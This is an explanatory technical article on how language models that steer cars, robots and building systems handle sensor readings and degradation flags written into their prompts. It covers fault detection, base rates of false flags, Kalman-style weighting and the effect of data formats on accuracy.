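# Language models acting on live sensor data: how degradation flags in the prompt affect reliability

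## From sensor reading to model decision

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also help run physical equipment, including robots, radio links to moving cars, and the heating and security systems of large buildings. The model works from a written summary of sensor measurements and produces text that other software turns into an action. Sensor data can become unreliable when lenses fog over, gauges drift or messages arrive late, so some designers attach a warning called a degradation flag to a sensor's data and expect the model to rely less on that sensor while the flag is set.

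Commercial use in late 2026 is cautious. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, reported that Honeywell had tried its AI agents on about 900 pieces of equipment at Nvidia's headquarters but had not switched on the platform's autonomous mode, so the agents advise and human operators decide. General-purpose models can already steer machines with some success. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid after five practice episodes at each task. Real robots are harder. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, reported in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the top language model completed about one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark, and that each completed task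 took roughly 30 minutes and cost about $115.

### What the model receives

A language model takes its input as a sequence of tokens, or short chunks of text, so it cannot read a voltage or a radar echo directly. A common word is usually one token, and a long number is several. The prompt is all the text the model gets before it answers, typically the designer's instructions, the current readings and a question or a menu of permitted actions. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Vision-language models also accept images, so a camera frame can go in as a picture. A GPS fix or a force reading normally has to be converted to text first, a step called serialisation.

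*IoT-LLM* (An, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists three obstacles to pasting raw sensor readings into a prompt. The software that cuts text into tokens often splits numbers at places that do not match their digits, which makes comparison and arithmetic harder. Long runs of figures are also hard for a model to interpret, and ten seconds from a three-axis motion sensor sampling 100 times a second produce 3,000 values. Finally, a bare series lacks metadata such as the unit, the sampling rate and where on the body or machine the sensor sits. The paper's remedy was to thin the series, fix the number of decimals, put spaces between digits, compute the mean and variance with ordinary code, and write the metadata out in words. Without these steps, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, chose the right one of three human activities 37.3% of the time, against 33% for guessing. That score is no guide to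 how models perform in 2026, but a missing unit is still a problem because even a more capable model cannot recover a fact that the prompt leaves out.

### One foggy road

Suppose a car has two modalities, or kinds of sensor input: a camera and a radar. It is on a foggy road, 41 metres behind a slow lorry. The fog blinds the camera but has little effect on the radar.

The first step is measurement. The camera delivers a grey frame, and the vehicle-detection software finds no vehicles in it. The radar detects an object 41 metres away, closing at 9 metres per second, which leaves about four and a half seconds before the gap closes.

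Next, a health check tests the data for degradation, meaning any state in which a sensor's output is less informative than normal. The camera in the fog counts as degraded even though its hardware works perfectly. The check can be a simple rule, such as a minimum contrast for the frame, or a classifier trained on good and bad frames. It outputs the degradation flag, which is either a yes/no value or a graded score such as 0.8 out of 1.

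The software then combines the readings and flags into one piece of text. The model might receive "Camera: no vehicle detected, status degraded. Radar: object at 41 m, closing at 9 m/s, status normal. Choose: keep speed, slow down, or stop." The flag is now one word among about two dozen. No mechanism links "degraded" to "no vehicle detected" and gives that reading less weight. The model can make that connection only if it has learned in training how such sentences work.

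The model's output is also text, such as "slow down", perhaps with a reason and a stated confidence. One kind of error this introduces is hallucination, a statement about the world or the data that the input does not support. This car has no LiDAR (laser ranging), so "LiDAR confirms that the lane is clear" would be a hallucination. Another is poor calibration, where the model's stated confidence does not match how often it is right. If only six in ten of the decisions it marks as 90% certain turn out correct, the model is overconfident, and software that acts only when the model is "90% certain" will act too often.

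Last, ordinary code reads the output and sends a command to the brakes. The same code can also overrule the model, or it can mask the problem by deleting the camera's line before the model gets the prompt or by removing "keep speed" from the model's options whenever the camera has a flag. Masking makes the result depend much less on how the model treats the word "degraded". Industrial firms have a reason to keep such code. Honeywell's technology chief, Suresh Venkatarayalu, told a conference in October 2026 that customers demand 99.9999% accuracy while frontier models "could be at 85%" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*). He also told Lichtenberg that he would not deploy the agents without his own control system in place.

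In *ENWAR 3.0*, Nazar, Celik and colleagues (2026) built a controller for roadside radio links that follows the same chain, from sensors through a health classifier and a structured prompt to an action.

### Weights that someone sets, and weights that nobody sets

Engineers were combining imperfect sensors long before language models existed. The general name is sensor fusion, and its best-known tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, explain its core with two thermometers on one computer chip. Each has some random error, and the size of that error is its variance, the average squared distance between reading and truth. The best weighted average gives each reading a weight in proportion to one divided by its variance:

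weight of camera = (1/σ²_camera) / (1/σ²_camera + 1/σ²_radar)

Here σ² is a sensor's error variance. Suppose the fog thins enough for the camera software to detect the lorry, and the camera gives a distance of 50 metres while the radar gives 41. If both sensors had their clear-weather typical error, say 2 metres (a variance of 4), each would get half the weight and the combined estimate would be 45.5 metres. If fog triples the camera's typical error to 6 metres, its variance rises to 36, its weight drops to one tenth, and the combined estimate becomes 41.9 metres.

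Giving the camera a weight of one tenth brings the variance of the combined estimate to 3.6, slightly better than the 4 of the radar alone. Pei and colleagues write that a poor instrument still carries useful information and should be discarded only if one has no confidence in it at all. So in the classical account, the right response to a degraded sensor is usually to reduce its weight, and seldom to set it to zero.

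This relies on the standard filter's assumptions that errors are random and unbiased, which fog can break. If fog makes every lorry look farther away than it is, the camera's reading, even at a tenth of the weight, pulls the estimate in the dangerous direction each time, and averaging more frames will not help. A blind camera's "no vehicle detected" is worse because it is hardly a measurement of the road, so dropping the camera is reasonable in that case.

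The weight the engineer chooses is a number in the program, so a colleague can look it up, test it and change it. The weight doesn't have to be fixed. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) point to adaptive Kalman filters, which estimate each sensor's uncertainty from its own measurements as they come in.

A language model has no explicit sensor weight that a designer can look up. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) contrast traditional fusion, where engineers set the weights or fit them to data, with language models, where the weighting is implicit in what the model learned during training. In their tests, the model often favoured a person's claim over numerical sensor data that contradicted it. Writing "status degraded" in the prompt asks the model to rely less on the camera but does not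 guarantee that it will. Designers usually find out how much weight the camera gets by changing the prompt and watching the output.

The main reason to accept this is that a Kalman filter handles only quantities specified in advance. It cannot use a message that a road crew has closed the left lane, or the common knowledge that lorries slow down on hills. Language models are good at using such information. Samani and Atkeson describe a household robot, COCO-TAMP, that draws on a language model's knowledge of where people usually keep things. It combines this knowledge with a conventional method that holds a probability for each possible location and updates it on new evidence using Bayes' rule. In simulation, planning and execution time fell by 62.7% on average compared with a version that lacked the knowledge. When the designers instead asked the model to revise the location estimates itself,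 the robot failed in three of five simulated trials, while the versions with Bayesian updating completed the tasks. Five trials is a very small sample, but the result fits a sensible division of labour in which the model supplies knowledge and an explicit calculation updates the probabilities.

### Reporting a flag, using it, and using it well

Designers who send flags directly to a model have given up that division, at least in part. They need to know whether the model can report the flag, whether the flag changes its decision, and whether that change makes the decision better. They can easily test one of these and believe they have tested all three.

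Flag recognition, which means reporting which sensor is flagged as degraded, is the easy part for a model. When the camera is flagged and the model is asked which sensor is degraded, it answers "the camera". A careful tester would also move the flag to the radar and check that the answer changes to match, since a grey image or the word "fog" elsewhere in the prompt could be enough to produce "the camera" without the flag.

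Flag use is how much the decision changes when only the flag changes. To measure it, run the foggy scene twice, once with the camera marked "degraded" and once with it marked "normal", and leave every other character alone. If the output is "keep speed" both times, the flag has done nothing, and the car is closing on a lorry with a model that can name the faulty sensor perfectly well. (An unchanged "slow down" is harder to read. Perhaps the radar echo was enough by itself, in which case the flag had nothing to add. A fair test needs scenes in which the flag ought to tip the balance.)

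Some current models can identify the more reliable source without using that information in their decisions. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models written scenarios in which two sources disagree and each has a track record. One request asked which source had the better record. A separate request, which did not include the earlier answer, asked which account to support. The researchers then swapped the two records to see whether the model's choice changed. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records moved its choices by 0.0 percentage points. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol both identified the better source every time, but the swap moved their choices by 6.3 and 100 points respectively. The scenarios involved schedules, locations and permissions rather than live sensors, and a track record gives more information than a one-word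 flag. Still, the results show that a model's correct answer to a question about a flag is not enough to infer that the flag will affect its decisions.

The study could measure only influence, not whether moving by 100 points is good, because the scenarios had no correct answer at that stage. Driving decisions do have correct answers, or at least better and worse ones, and a flag can easily push a model towards a worse one. A model that outputs "stop" whenever any sensor has a flag would have high flag use, but it would also halt in a live traffic lane when the radar shows an empty road ahead and other cars are coming up behind in the same fog. The flag may also be wrong. Venkatarayalu estimated that 90% to 95% of the alarms in the security and access-control system at Nvidia's headquarters were false. Those were building alarms, not sensor flags, but if a model obeyed flags of that quality,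 most of the sensors it ignored would be good.

A reliability label can also shift a model's answer in a way the label doesn't justify. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, answered multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor whose reliability was stated. At 25%, which is chance level, the hint carries no information and should change nothing. At 0%, it is evidence against the option it names, because a predictor that is never right has ruled that option out. Both models shifted substantially towards the hinted option in both cases. The average shift was larger at a stated reliability of 1% than at 5%. With the fogged camera, a model making the same error would react to the health score and still lean towards "no vehicle detected". To catch this, testers have to compare the model's decisions with what was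 actually on the road, over many scenes, and count needless stops as well as collisions.

A model's explanation of its decision cannot replace any of these tests. Suppose the model outputs, "The camera is degraded by fog, so I am relying on radar and slowing down." This does not show that the flag affected the decision. The model writes explanations the way it writes any other text, by choosing likely tokens, and the words "degraded" and "fog" in the prompt make this sentence likely whatever led to the action. The model might have slowed down because of the grey image alone, even without a flag. If the software sends the brake command before the model writes its reasons, those reasons cannot have influenced the braking. The model can also give an equally plausible explanation about fog when it slows down needlessly on an empty road.

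## How a degradation flag is produced, and how often it is wrong

A detector is the health check that produces a degradation flag, and it can miss a real fault or flag a healthy sensor. Some faults are obvious in the data while others don't show up at all, so a detector that works well for one kind of fault can be useless for another.

### What one sensor can reveal about itself

*Tureis* (2026), which covers faults in smart-home devices, compares the true series x[k], where k counts the readings, with the reported series. If a fault starts at reading τ, a stuck sensor reports the same value from then on. A noisy sensor reports x[k] plus a larger random error than usual, and a drifting sensor reports x[k] + d(k − τ), where the error d builds up slowly. The names vary between papers. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses "drift" for a constant offset, which other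 engineers call a bias, and cites offsets in aerospace work of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value.

| Fault | What happens to the data | What a detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Readings scatter more than usual | The sensor's own recent history |
| Stuck value | The same number repeats | Its own history, if the true quantity normally varies |
| Dropout | Readings stop arriving | A clock |
| Stale data | An old reading arrives as if it were new | A reliable timestamp, or else a second sensor |
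| Blockage | Dirt, fog or an object hides the scene | Often the sensor's own data, such as lost contrast; a second sensor if the blocked view resembles an empty one |
| Bias | Every reading is off by the same amount | A second sensor or a physical model |
| Drift | The error grows slowly | A second sensor, a physical model or recalibration |
| Spoofing | Someone feeds in a false but plausible signal | A second sensor or a physical model, unless the fake is crude |

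A thermometer that reads 1.5 degrees too high in a 20-degree room produces the same numbers as a perfect one in a 21.5-degree room, so no analysis of those numbers can expose the bias. Drift is nearly as hard to catch. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System (IOOS, 2020) warns in its manual for temperature and salinity sensors that automated real-time checks will most likely miss it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) singles out gradual calibration drift as particularly dangerous because the car keeps running while its sensors' readings slowly diverge.

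A physical model can sometimes reveal a wrong reading without a second sensor. A car cannot move 200 metres in a tenth of a second, and a tank cannot fill while its only inlet is shut, so readings that imply either must be wrong. A spoofer can stay within such limits by shifting a false GPS position slowly. Detecting this requires an independent measurement, such as wheel speed.

Comparing two sensors, such as a camera and a radar, can show that they disagree but not which one is at fault. Possenti and colleagues describe one diagnosis method that assumes the radar is fault-free and uses it as the reference. If the radar failed, the method could wrongly flag the camera. Possenti and colleagues also point out that sensor fusion can keep the combined estimate good despite a fault, without identifying which sensor needs repair. At sea, the ideal is to place two instruments of different design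 side by side, but IOOS notes that cost often rules this out. Instruments farther apart are a poor substitute, because readings can differ greatly across less than ten metres of depth.

### From readings to a flag

A detector computes features, which are summary numbers that tend to change when a fault occurs, such as the contrast of a camera image or the number of points a LiDAR returns. It then turns the features into a score and compares the score with a threshold.

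The IOOS spike test flags a reading based on how far it is from the average of the readings just before and just after it. IOOS gives example thresholds of 3 °C for "suspect" and 8 °C for "fail". If three successive readings are 12.0, 17.2 and 12.4 °C, the first and last average 12.2 °C, so the middle one is 5.0 °C away and is flagged as suspect. A middle reading of 21 °C would fail. The test needs the following reading, so it always runs one step late.

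The choice of threshold depends mostly on local experience. For its test of how fast a reading changes, IOOS warns that a low limit triggers too many false alarms and a high one makes the test ineffective. One of its examples sets the limit at three standard deviations of the readings from the previous 25 hours, a window that covers the daily and tidal cycles. But if a sensor gradually gets noisier, this limit widens too.

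Many designs add a persistence rule, which raises the flag only after the score has stayed bad for several samples. The IOOS flat-line test, for example, marks the latest reading as suspect after three equal readings in a row and as failed after five. A recovery rule determines when the flag comes down. If the same threshold raises and clears the flag, a score hovering near it can make the flag go up and down repeatedly, so designers may require a clearly better score, or a longer run of good samples, before clearing it. The roadside controller of Nazar and colleagues evaluates each sensor over five time steps and excludes a degraded one until its score recovers. Its classifier reached 99.1% accuracy on degradations made in software.

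Training a classifier takes many labelled examples of faulty data. Real ones are scarce, so researchers damage good data on purpose. Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit with 94 routines for doing this to camera, LiDAR and radar data. In *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, Aher (2026) trained a camera monitor on driving images with twelve kinds of artificial damage. The monitor recognised fog, rain and snow in real images with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 84.2%.

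Aher also checked whether the warnings came early enough to be useful. As the damage increased, a standard object detector lost a fifth of its accuracy under seven of the twelve kinds, and for all seven the monitor warned, on average, before that point. It also warned under the other five, where the object detector never lost that much. Whether those warnings count as false alarms depends on what the flag is for. Rain was one of the seven kinds that hurt Aher's object detector. In *Hidden Hazards* (2026), simulated rain did not change the collision rate of the driving models under test, and the detector built for them does not flag rain. A camera can therefore be degraded for one purpose and adequate for another in the same rain, and the word "degraded" does not specify the purpose.

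### Yes/no flags, graded scores and error ranges

A yes/no flag is easy to test and easy for other software to act on, but it discards severity. If the flag is set whenever a health score falls below 0.6, frames scoring 0.59 and 0.05 get the same flag, and a frame scoring 0.61 gets no flag, just like a frame with a perfect score.

A graded score keeps the severity and usually loses the cause. Aher's monitor estimates a severity s, between 0 and 1, for each kind of damage and multiplies the results:

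health = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

The exponent w is larger for damage that Aher considers more dangerous, at 1.84 for a covered lens, 1.30 for fog and 0.77 for dark image corners. Fog of severity 0.4 gives a health of 0.6^1.30, or 0.51. A covered lens of severity 0.3 gives 0.7^1.84, or 0.52. Both count as "critical", but the fog weakens everything in the distance, while a blob on the lens may hide one pedestrian completely and leave the rest of the picture sharp. Aher's monitor also outputs the cause, but a designer who passes only the score to a language model leaves it out.

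Averaged scores can hide more, including a complete failure on one measure. *A Governance Model for IoT Data in Global Manufacturing* (2026) describes a weighted score that combines completeness, accuracy, freshness, consistency and validity, and triggers an alert when it falls below an agreed level. With equal weights, a data feed that scored 0 for freshness and 1 for everything else would still score 0.8 overall. Aher's multiplication avoids this, because a severity of 1 for any single kind of damage reduces the whole score to zero.

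An error range such as "41 m, typical error 2 m" is the most useful form for calculation, because the square of the typical error is the variance that sets a sensor's weight in a Kalman filter. IOOS urges operators to publish an error range with their data. Both the range and the filter account only for random errors, and a range taken from a calibration sheet doesn't change as the sensor drifts.

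*Beyond Thresholds* (Sofat and Sodhi, 2026) tests a system that computes quality and uncertainty before a language model chooses an action. The system monitors refrigerated goods in transit, mainly milk, and "quality" refers to the milk, not the sensor data. Conventional software turns the temperature history into four numbers: remaining shelf life, rate of spoilage, uncertainty of the shelf-life estimate, and risk of spoiling before delivery. The language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, uses these numbers but cannot change them. It ranks five possible actions, such as rerouting the shipment or changing the storage temperature. This approach has a clear advantage over a simple alarm, because milk held at 6.5 °C loses about 40% of its shelf life without ever triggering an 8 °C alarm.

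Of the four numbers, only the uncertainty is designed to allow for sensor error. The software recalculates the shelf life 500 times with random thermometer errors, typically 0.5 °C, and random starting levels of bacteria, then divides the standard deviation of the results by their mean. Removing this number made no measurable difference to decisions. The system chose the best action in 99.0% of runs without it and 99.5% with it. The test was unlikely to show a large difference, because fixed rules that in practice never intervened scored 90.9%, and an exhaustive search without a language model scored 100%.

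Sofat and Sodhi simulated the shipments, temperatures and sensor noise, and took the reference shelf lives for milk from published dairy studies. Random noise was the only sensor fault they simulated. A thermometer that had drifted two degrees low would have read 4.5 °C for milk at 6.5 °C, and the system would have forecast a long shelf life with no extra uncertainty to signal the error.

### Quality codes already in use

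Many factories exchange data through OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial machines that attaches a 32-bit status code to values. The top two bits mark the value as good, uncertain or bad. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the standard, requires receiving software to check the code before using a value, treat uncertain values with care and never use bad ones.

Other bits give a reason, and the reasons in the OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* include a failed sensor (bad), a possible calibration fault (uncertain) and a last good value kept after a connection broke (uncertain). Even a number that somebody typed in by hand after disconnecting the input can be marked "good". The standard leaves receivers to detect stale data from timestamps, which can be misleading. After a connection is lost, the server's timestamp records when the server last checked the connection, and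 the time when the value was last known to be true is no longer available.

Robots often run on ROS (Robot Operating System), a set of open-source software. ROS's *DiagnosticStatus* message gives each component, such as a camera, one of four levels: OK (0), WARN (1), ERROR (2) or STALE (3). It does not define "stale". A related ROS message, *HealthStatus*, uses the word for a component that has not started up or whose status is unknown. Beam Bots' *BB.Diagnostic*, part of a robot framework that follows the ROS levels, uses it for a component that has sent no recent updates. Code that reads the numbers as a scale of severity would also treat a STALE camera as worse than one with an ERROR.

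Oceanographers attach flags to individual readings. NOAA's *Manual for Real-Time Oceanographic Data Quality Control Flags* (2020), from the US ocean and weather agency, sets out the scheme known as QARTOD. Its flags are 1 for pass, 2 for not evaluated, 3 for "suspect or of high interest", 4 for fail and 9 for missing. A reading's primary flag is the worst result from all the tests run on it. Flag 3 includes "of high interest" because an unusual reading may be an important one. For example, NOAA notes that automatic deletion would erase a sudden burst of wind from a thunderstorm from the record.

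Flag 2 marks data that nobody has checked, as distinct from data known to be good. NOAA discourages its use, but the newest reading has to carry it for the spike test until the next one arrives, so the most recent data in a live system can also be the least checked. Other schemes blur the distinction. ocean-uhh's *Automatic QC flagging*, a guide to processing ocean data, shows that 2 means "probably good data" in the OceanSITES scheme. Cognite's *Reference* for its industrial data platform specifies that a missing status code counts as good. If a detector crashed and stopped writing codes, the data that followed would therefore appear healthy.

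### How often a raised flag is right

Suppose that 2% of a sensor's samples are degraded, and that a detector catches 99% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 samples, 200 are degraded and 9,800 are good. The detector flags 198 of the degraded samples and 98 of the good ones, so 198 of its 296 flags are right:

(0.02 × 0.99) / (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0198 / 0.0296 ≈ 67%

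When 2% of samples are degraded and the detector is 99% accurate on good and bad samples alike, a third of its flags are on good data, because good samples outnumber bad ones 49 to 1. The share of false flags rises as faults become rarer. If one sample in 1,000 is degraded, 91% of flags are wrong, which is in the range that Honeywell's technology chief estimated for the building alarms at Nvidia's headquarters. A less accurate detector also raises the share of false flags. With 2% of samples degraded and 84% accuracy on both kinds, only about one flag in ten would be right. The absence of a flag is far more dependable. In the first example, only 2 of the 9,704 samples without a flag are degraded.

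Requiring two flags in a row reduces false alarms, but less so when the detector's errors are correlated. If the sensor stays in the same state for both samples and the errors are independent, two false alarms in a row have a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and 99.5% of double flags are right. But errors in neighbouring samples are rarely independent, because low sun that causes a false alarm in one camera frame is still there a tenth of a second later. The table gives the share of double flags that are right if each false alarm has a 50% or 90% chance of being followed by another, with missed detections still independent.

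| Flags required in a row | Independent false alarms | 50% chance of a repeat | 90% chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 80% | 69% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 97% | 75% |

Waiting for more flags misses some real faults and loses time. With five flags required, the chance of confirming a real fault in its first five samples falls from 99% to 95%. For the car closing on a lorry at 9 metres per second, four extra frames at ten frames a second take 0.4 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 3.6 metres. When false alarms tend to repeat, adding a check that fails for different reasons usually helps more than waiting longer. Low sun does not affect a radar, so comparing the camera's detections with the radar's can clear a false alarm that the next fifty camera frames would repeat.

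## Writing readings and flags as text

After a detector raises a flag, software has to write it into the prompt alongside the readings. The readings can go in as a list of numbers, a few statistics, a sentence that compares them with a limit, or a single word. The shorter forms leave the model less work but give it less data to check.

### One sensor, written four ways

Suppose a carbon dioxide (CO2) sensor in a meeting room reports every ten minutes. From 10:00 to 10:50 its readings are 642, 711, 793, 1040, 1040 and 1040 parts per million (ppm), and the building's limit is 1,000 ppm. Three identical readings in a row are unlikely in a room full of people, so a flat-line test marks the sensor as suspect. In JSON, a common data format that gives every value a name, the software could write any of these:

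```
Raw:         {"sensor":"co2_room4","unit":"ppm","start":"10:00","step":"10 min","values":[642,711,793,1040,1040,1040],"sensor_quality":"suspect"}
Summary:     {"sensor":"co2_room4","unit":"ppm","from":"10:00","to":"10:50","min":642,"mean":878,"max":1040,"trend":"rising","sensor_quality":"suspect"}
Comparison:  {"sensor":"co2_room4","unit":"ppm","time":"10:50","value":1040,"limit":1000,"status":"4% above limit","sensor_quality":"suspect"}
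Flag:        {"sensor":"co2_room4","time":"10:50","co2":"high","sensor_quality":"suspect"}
```

The prose versions carry the same content:

```
Raw:         CO2 in room 4, in ppm, every 10 minutes from 10:00 to 10:50: 642, 711, 793, 1040, 1040, 1040. Sensor quality: suspect.
Summary:     CO2 in room 4 from 10:00 to 10:50: minimum 642 ppm, mean 878 ppm, maximum 1040 ppm, rising. Sensor quality: suspect.
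Comparison:  At 10:50, CO2 in room 4 was 1040 ppm, 4% above the limit of 1000 ppm. Sensor quality: suspect.
Flag:        Room 4 at 10:50: CO2 high. Sensor quality: suspect.
```

The flag has no unit because it isn't a quantity. The token counts below are approximate and are based on a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) that groups digits in threes.

| Form | Tokens, JSON / prose | What it keeps | What it loses |
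|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 45 / 50 | Every reading, in order | Nothing measured, but the model has to know the limit and do the comparison |
| Summary | 50 / 40 | The range, the average and the overall direction | The order of the readings, and so the three repeats |
| Comparison | 40 / 35 | The latest reading, the limit and the gap between them | Everything before 10:50 |
| Flag | 25 / 20 | The verdict | The reading, the limit and the size of the gap |

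Prose is often shorter than JSON. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), it was about 30% shorter for timestamped sentences from a transcript. A summary of only six readings is not much shorter than the readings themselves. But if the sensor reported every second, the same fifty minutes would produce about 3,000 readings, which would take at least 6,000 tokens in raw form, while the summary would stay the same length.

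### Why long runs of digits are hard

A tokeniser that groups digits in threes turns 999 into one token and 1000 into two, "100" and "0". So 1000 shares a token with 100 but none with 999, and the model has to learn from examples that the extra "0" makes a number ten times as large. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, lists this inconsistent splitting of neighbouring values as a drawback of using a tokeniser built for ordinary language. Putting spaces between the digits, as An and colleagues did, makes the splits regular, but "1 0 4 0" can take seven tokens, while "1040" takes two. According to the survey, neither digit spacing nor writing readings as full sentences has an established advantage over a strong numerical method.

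Length is a separate problem. To find the highest of 3,000 readings without tools, a model has to compare thousands of tokens, while one line of code can find it exactly. *KairosVL* (2026), a time-series analysis project, tested commercial models on a few hours of data sampled every 30 seconds. When given the data as text, the models often copied long stretches of it into their reasoning and sometimes reached the response length limit. They were also less accurate than when given the same data as a plot, which took only about 1,500 tokens. A plot would show the flat stretch in the meeting-room data, but exact values are harder to read from it.

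Most designers process sensor data before putting it in the prompt. On a university bus fleet, *Flash-Fusion* (2025) cut token use by 98% and delay by 95% compared with pasting in the raw data.

### Zero, missing and stale

A cooling-water meter that reads 0 litres per minute may be correct, because the pump may be off. But some software also stores a 0 when no message arrives, and the model then gets the same text for an idle pump and a dead sensor. Other software repeats the last value, which makes a dead sensor look like a steady flow. A format can keep the three cases apart:

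```
Real zero:  {"flow":0,"unit":"L/min","measured_at":"10:50","now":"10:50","state":"measured"}
Missing:    {"flow":null,"unit":"L/min","measured_at":null,"now":"10:50","state":"missing"}
Stale:      {"flow":12,"unit":"L/min","measured_at":"10:20","now":"10:50","state":"stale"}
```

In JSON, "null" means that there is no value. The "now" field is necessary because a language model has no clock. The model can work out that a reading from 10:20 is half an hour old only if the prompt also gives the current time.

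Such errors are harder to spot once the software summarises the data. If five readings are 12 and the software stores a missing sixth as 0, the mean drops to 10 and the minimum to 0, and both look like real changes in the flow. Storing the gap as NaN ("not a number"), a special value in most programming languages, can cause the opposite error. Checking whether NaN is above or below any number always returns "false", so a program that writes "within limits" unless a reading is too high or too low will write "within limits" for a reading that never arrived.

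### JSON, tables or prose

Format usually matters less than content, although some models do badly with some formats. Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, cite an experiment by McMillan in which 11 models wrote database queries across 9,649 trials, using four formats that included JSON and Markdown. Format had no significant effect overall, and the changes for individual models ranged from −7.7% to +2.7%. The gap between the leading models and the open-source ones was 21 percentage points. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) gave one model the same software requirements as JSON and as prose and found no significant difference in how often its code was correct.

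The best format for tables varies between studies. In *LTEM* (2026), five models answered questions about the same tables in six formats, and average accuracy was 0.812 with HTML and 0.777 with LaTeX. In *TableEval* (2025), HTML and LaTeX scored about two points higher than Markdown. *TeleTables* (2026) tested tables from telecoms documents. Llama 3.3 70B scored 80.0% with JSON and 79.8% with HTML, and the JSON took 27% fewer tokens.

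JSON wastes tokens when every reading repeats the field names. *ONTO* (2026) found that the sensor values took up only a fraction of the tokens, and that a column layout, which states each name once, saved 46% to 51%. In *JTON* (2026), a similar layout used 32% fewer tokens than JSON. Average accuracy across ten models was 0.3 points higher, though Llama models improved and GPT-5.1 got worse.

Compact formats can also sharply reduce accuracy. Kutschka and Geiger tested TOON, a format that drops most of JSON's punctuation, on models that have to choose and call software tools. On one set of tasks, Mistral Small's accuracy fell from 89% with JSON to 53% with TOON. They suspect that smaller models have had too little exposure to the new syntax.

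Repeating the names may even improve accuracy. In *TABQAWORLD* (2026), JSON was slightly more accurate than LaTeX and Markdown despite using more tokens, possibly because each value stands next to its name. In a column layout with hundreds of rows, the word "suspect" can be thousands of tokens away from the heading "sensor_quality". None of these experiments tested sensor flags, so a designer who wants to save tokens with a column layout should first check that the model still connects each flag with the right sensor.

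### Doing the comparison before the model gets the data

Small models answer much more accurately when ordinary code first compares the readings with their limits. In *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing*, Varol, Kołodziej and colleagues (2026) tested five models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop and five that ran in the cloud. They asked the models yes/no questions, such as whether the air in a room was good enough to work in. The indoor data came from a hallway, a kitchen and an office at Tampere University in Finland, and the outdoor data from Helsinki, Katowice and Warsaw.

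Every prompt listed the acceptable range for each measurement. The raw version added only the readings. A second version replaced the readings with sentences such as "temperature is 33, exceeding the upper limit of 30 by 10%". The third kept those sentences and added two summary flags, one for air quality and one for comfort. The air-quality flag read either "safe" or "unsafe", with a short reason in brackets. The table gives average accuracy when the models answered without writing out their reasoning first.

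| Models and data | Raw readings | Comparisons | Comparisons and flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, indoor | 50.9% | 71.5% | 81.7% |
| Laptop, outdoor | 63.7% | 80.4% | 89.3% |
| Cloud, indoor | 74.5% | 74.3% | 88.6% |
| Cloud, outdoor | 90.3% | 89.7% | 94.8% |

With raw readings, the laptop models did no better than chance indoors. Adding comparisons and flags lengthened the average prompt by about a third, from 326 to 437 tokens, but hardly changed the response time. The cloud models improved with the flags but not with the comparisons, presumably because they could already do that arithmetic.

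The flags and the correct answers came from the same threshold rules, so the version with flags practically contains the answer and is a weak test of whether models understand air quality. It is a better test of whether they use a flag that settles the question. Even with the flags, the laptop models got 18% of the indoor questions wrong. Larger models were not always better at using the flags. Phi-4 Mini, which runs on a laptop, went from 50.0% to 97.4% correct indoors, while GPT-5.4 reached only 74.7% with the same flags.

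Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered often made their answers worse. GPT-5.4 mini lost 37.8 points indoors, averaged over the three versions of the prompt. Varol and colleagues examined ten wrong answers from GPT-5.4 nano, and in seven of them the model had correctly identified the exceeded limits but then given an answer that contradicted its reasoning. They suspect the wording of the questions was the cause. When the air is bad, the correct answer to "Are all measurements within safe limits?" is "no", but the correct answer to "Are any conditions outside acceptable limits?" is "yes". A designer can avoid the second kind of question, or replace yes and no with named actions such as "ventilate" and "do nothing".

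### When a simple rule does better

If code can already compare a reading with a limit, it can often make the whole decision. Liu, Wu and Liu (2025) tested this in *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Smart Grids*, using a simulated power grid with 255 measurements. They shifted three measurements by 15% in half of the test snapshots and had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B decide whether each snapshot was normal.

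The decision rule used z-scores, which express how unusual a reading is:

z = (reading − usual mean) / usual standard deviation

Liu and colleagues used a prompt that defined a reading as abnormal if its z-score was 3 or more in either direction. They wrote the measurements in four ways and reported the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real anomalies that the model detects).

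| What the prompt gave for each measurement | Tokens | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2,189 | 50.3% |
| Reading, mean and standard deviation | 4,287 | 65.3% |
| Reading, mean, standard deviation and z-score | 5,312 | 67.8% |
| Z-score only, without its sign | 2,203 | 77.9% |

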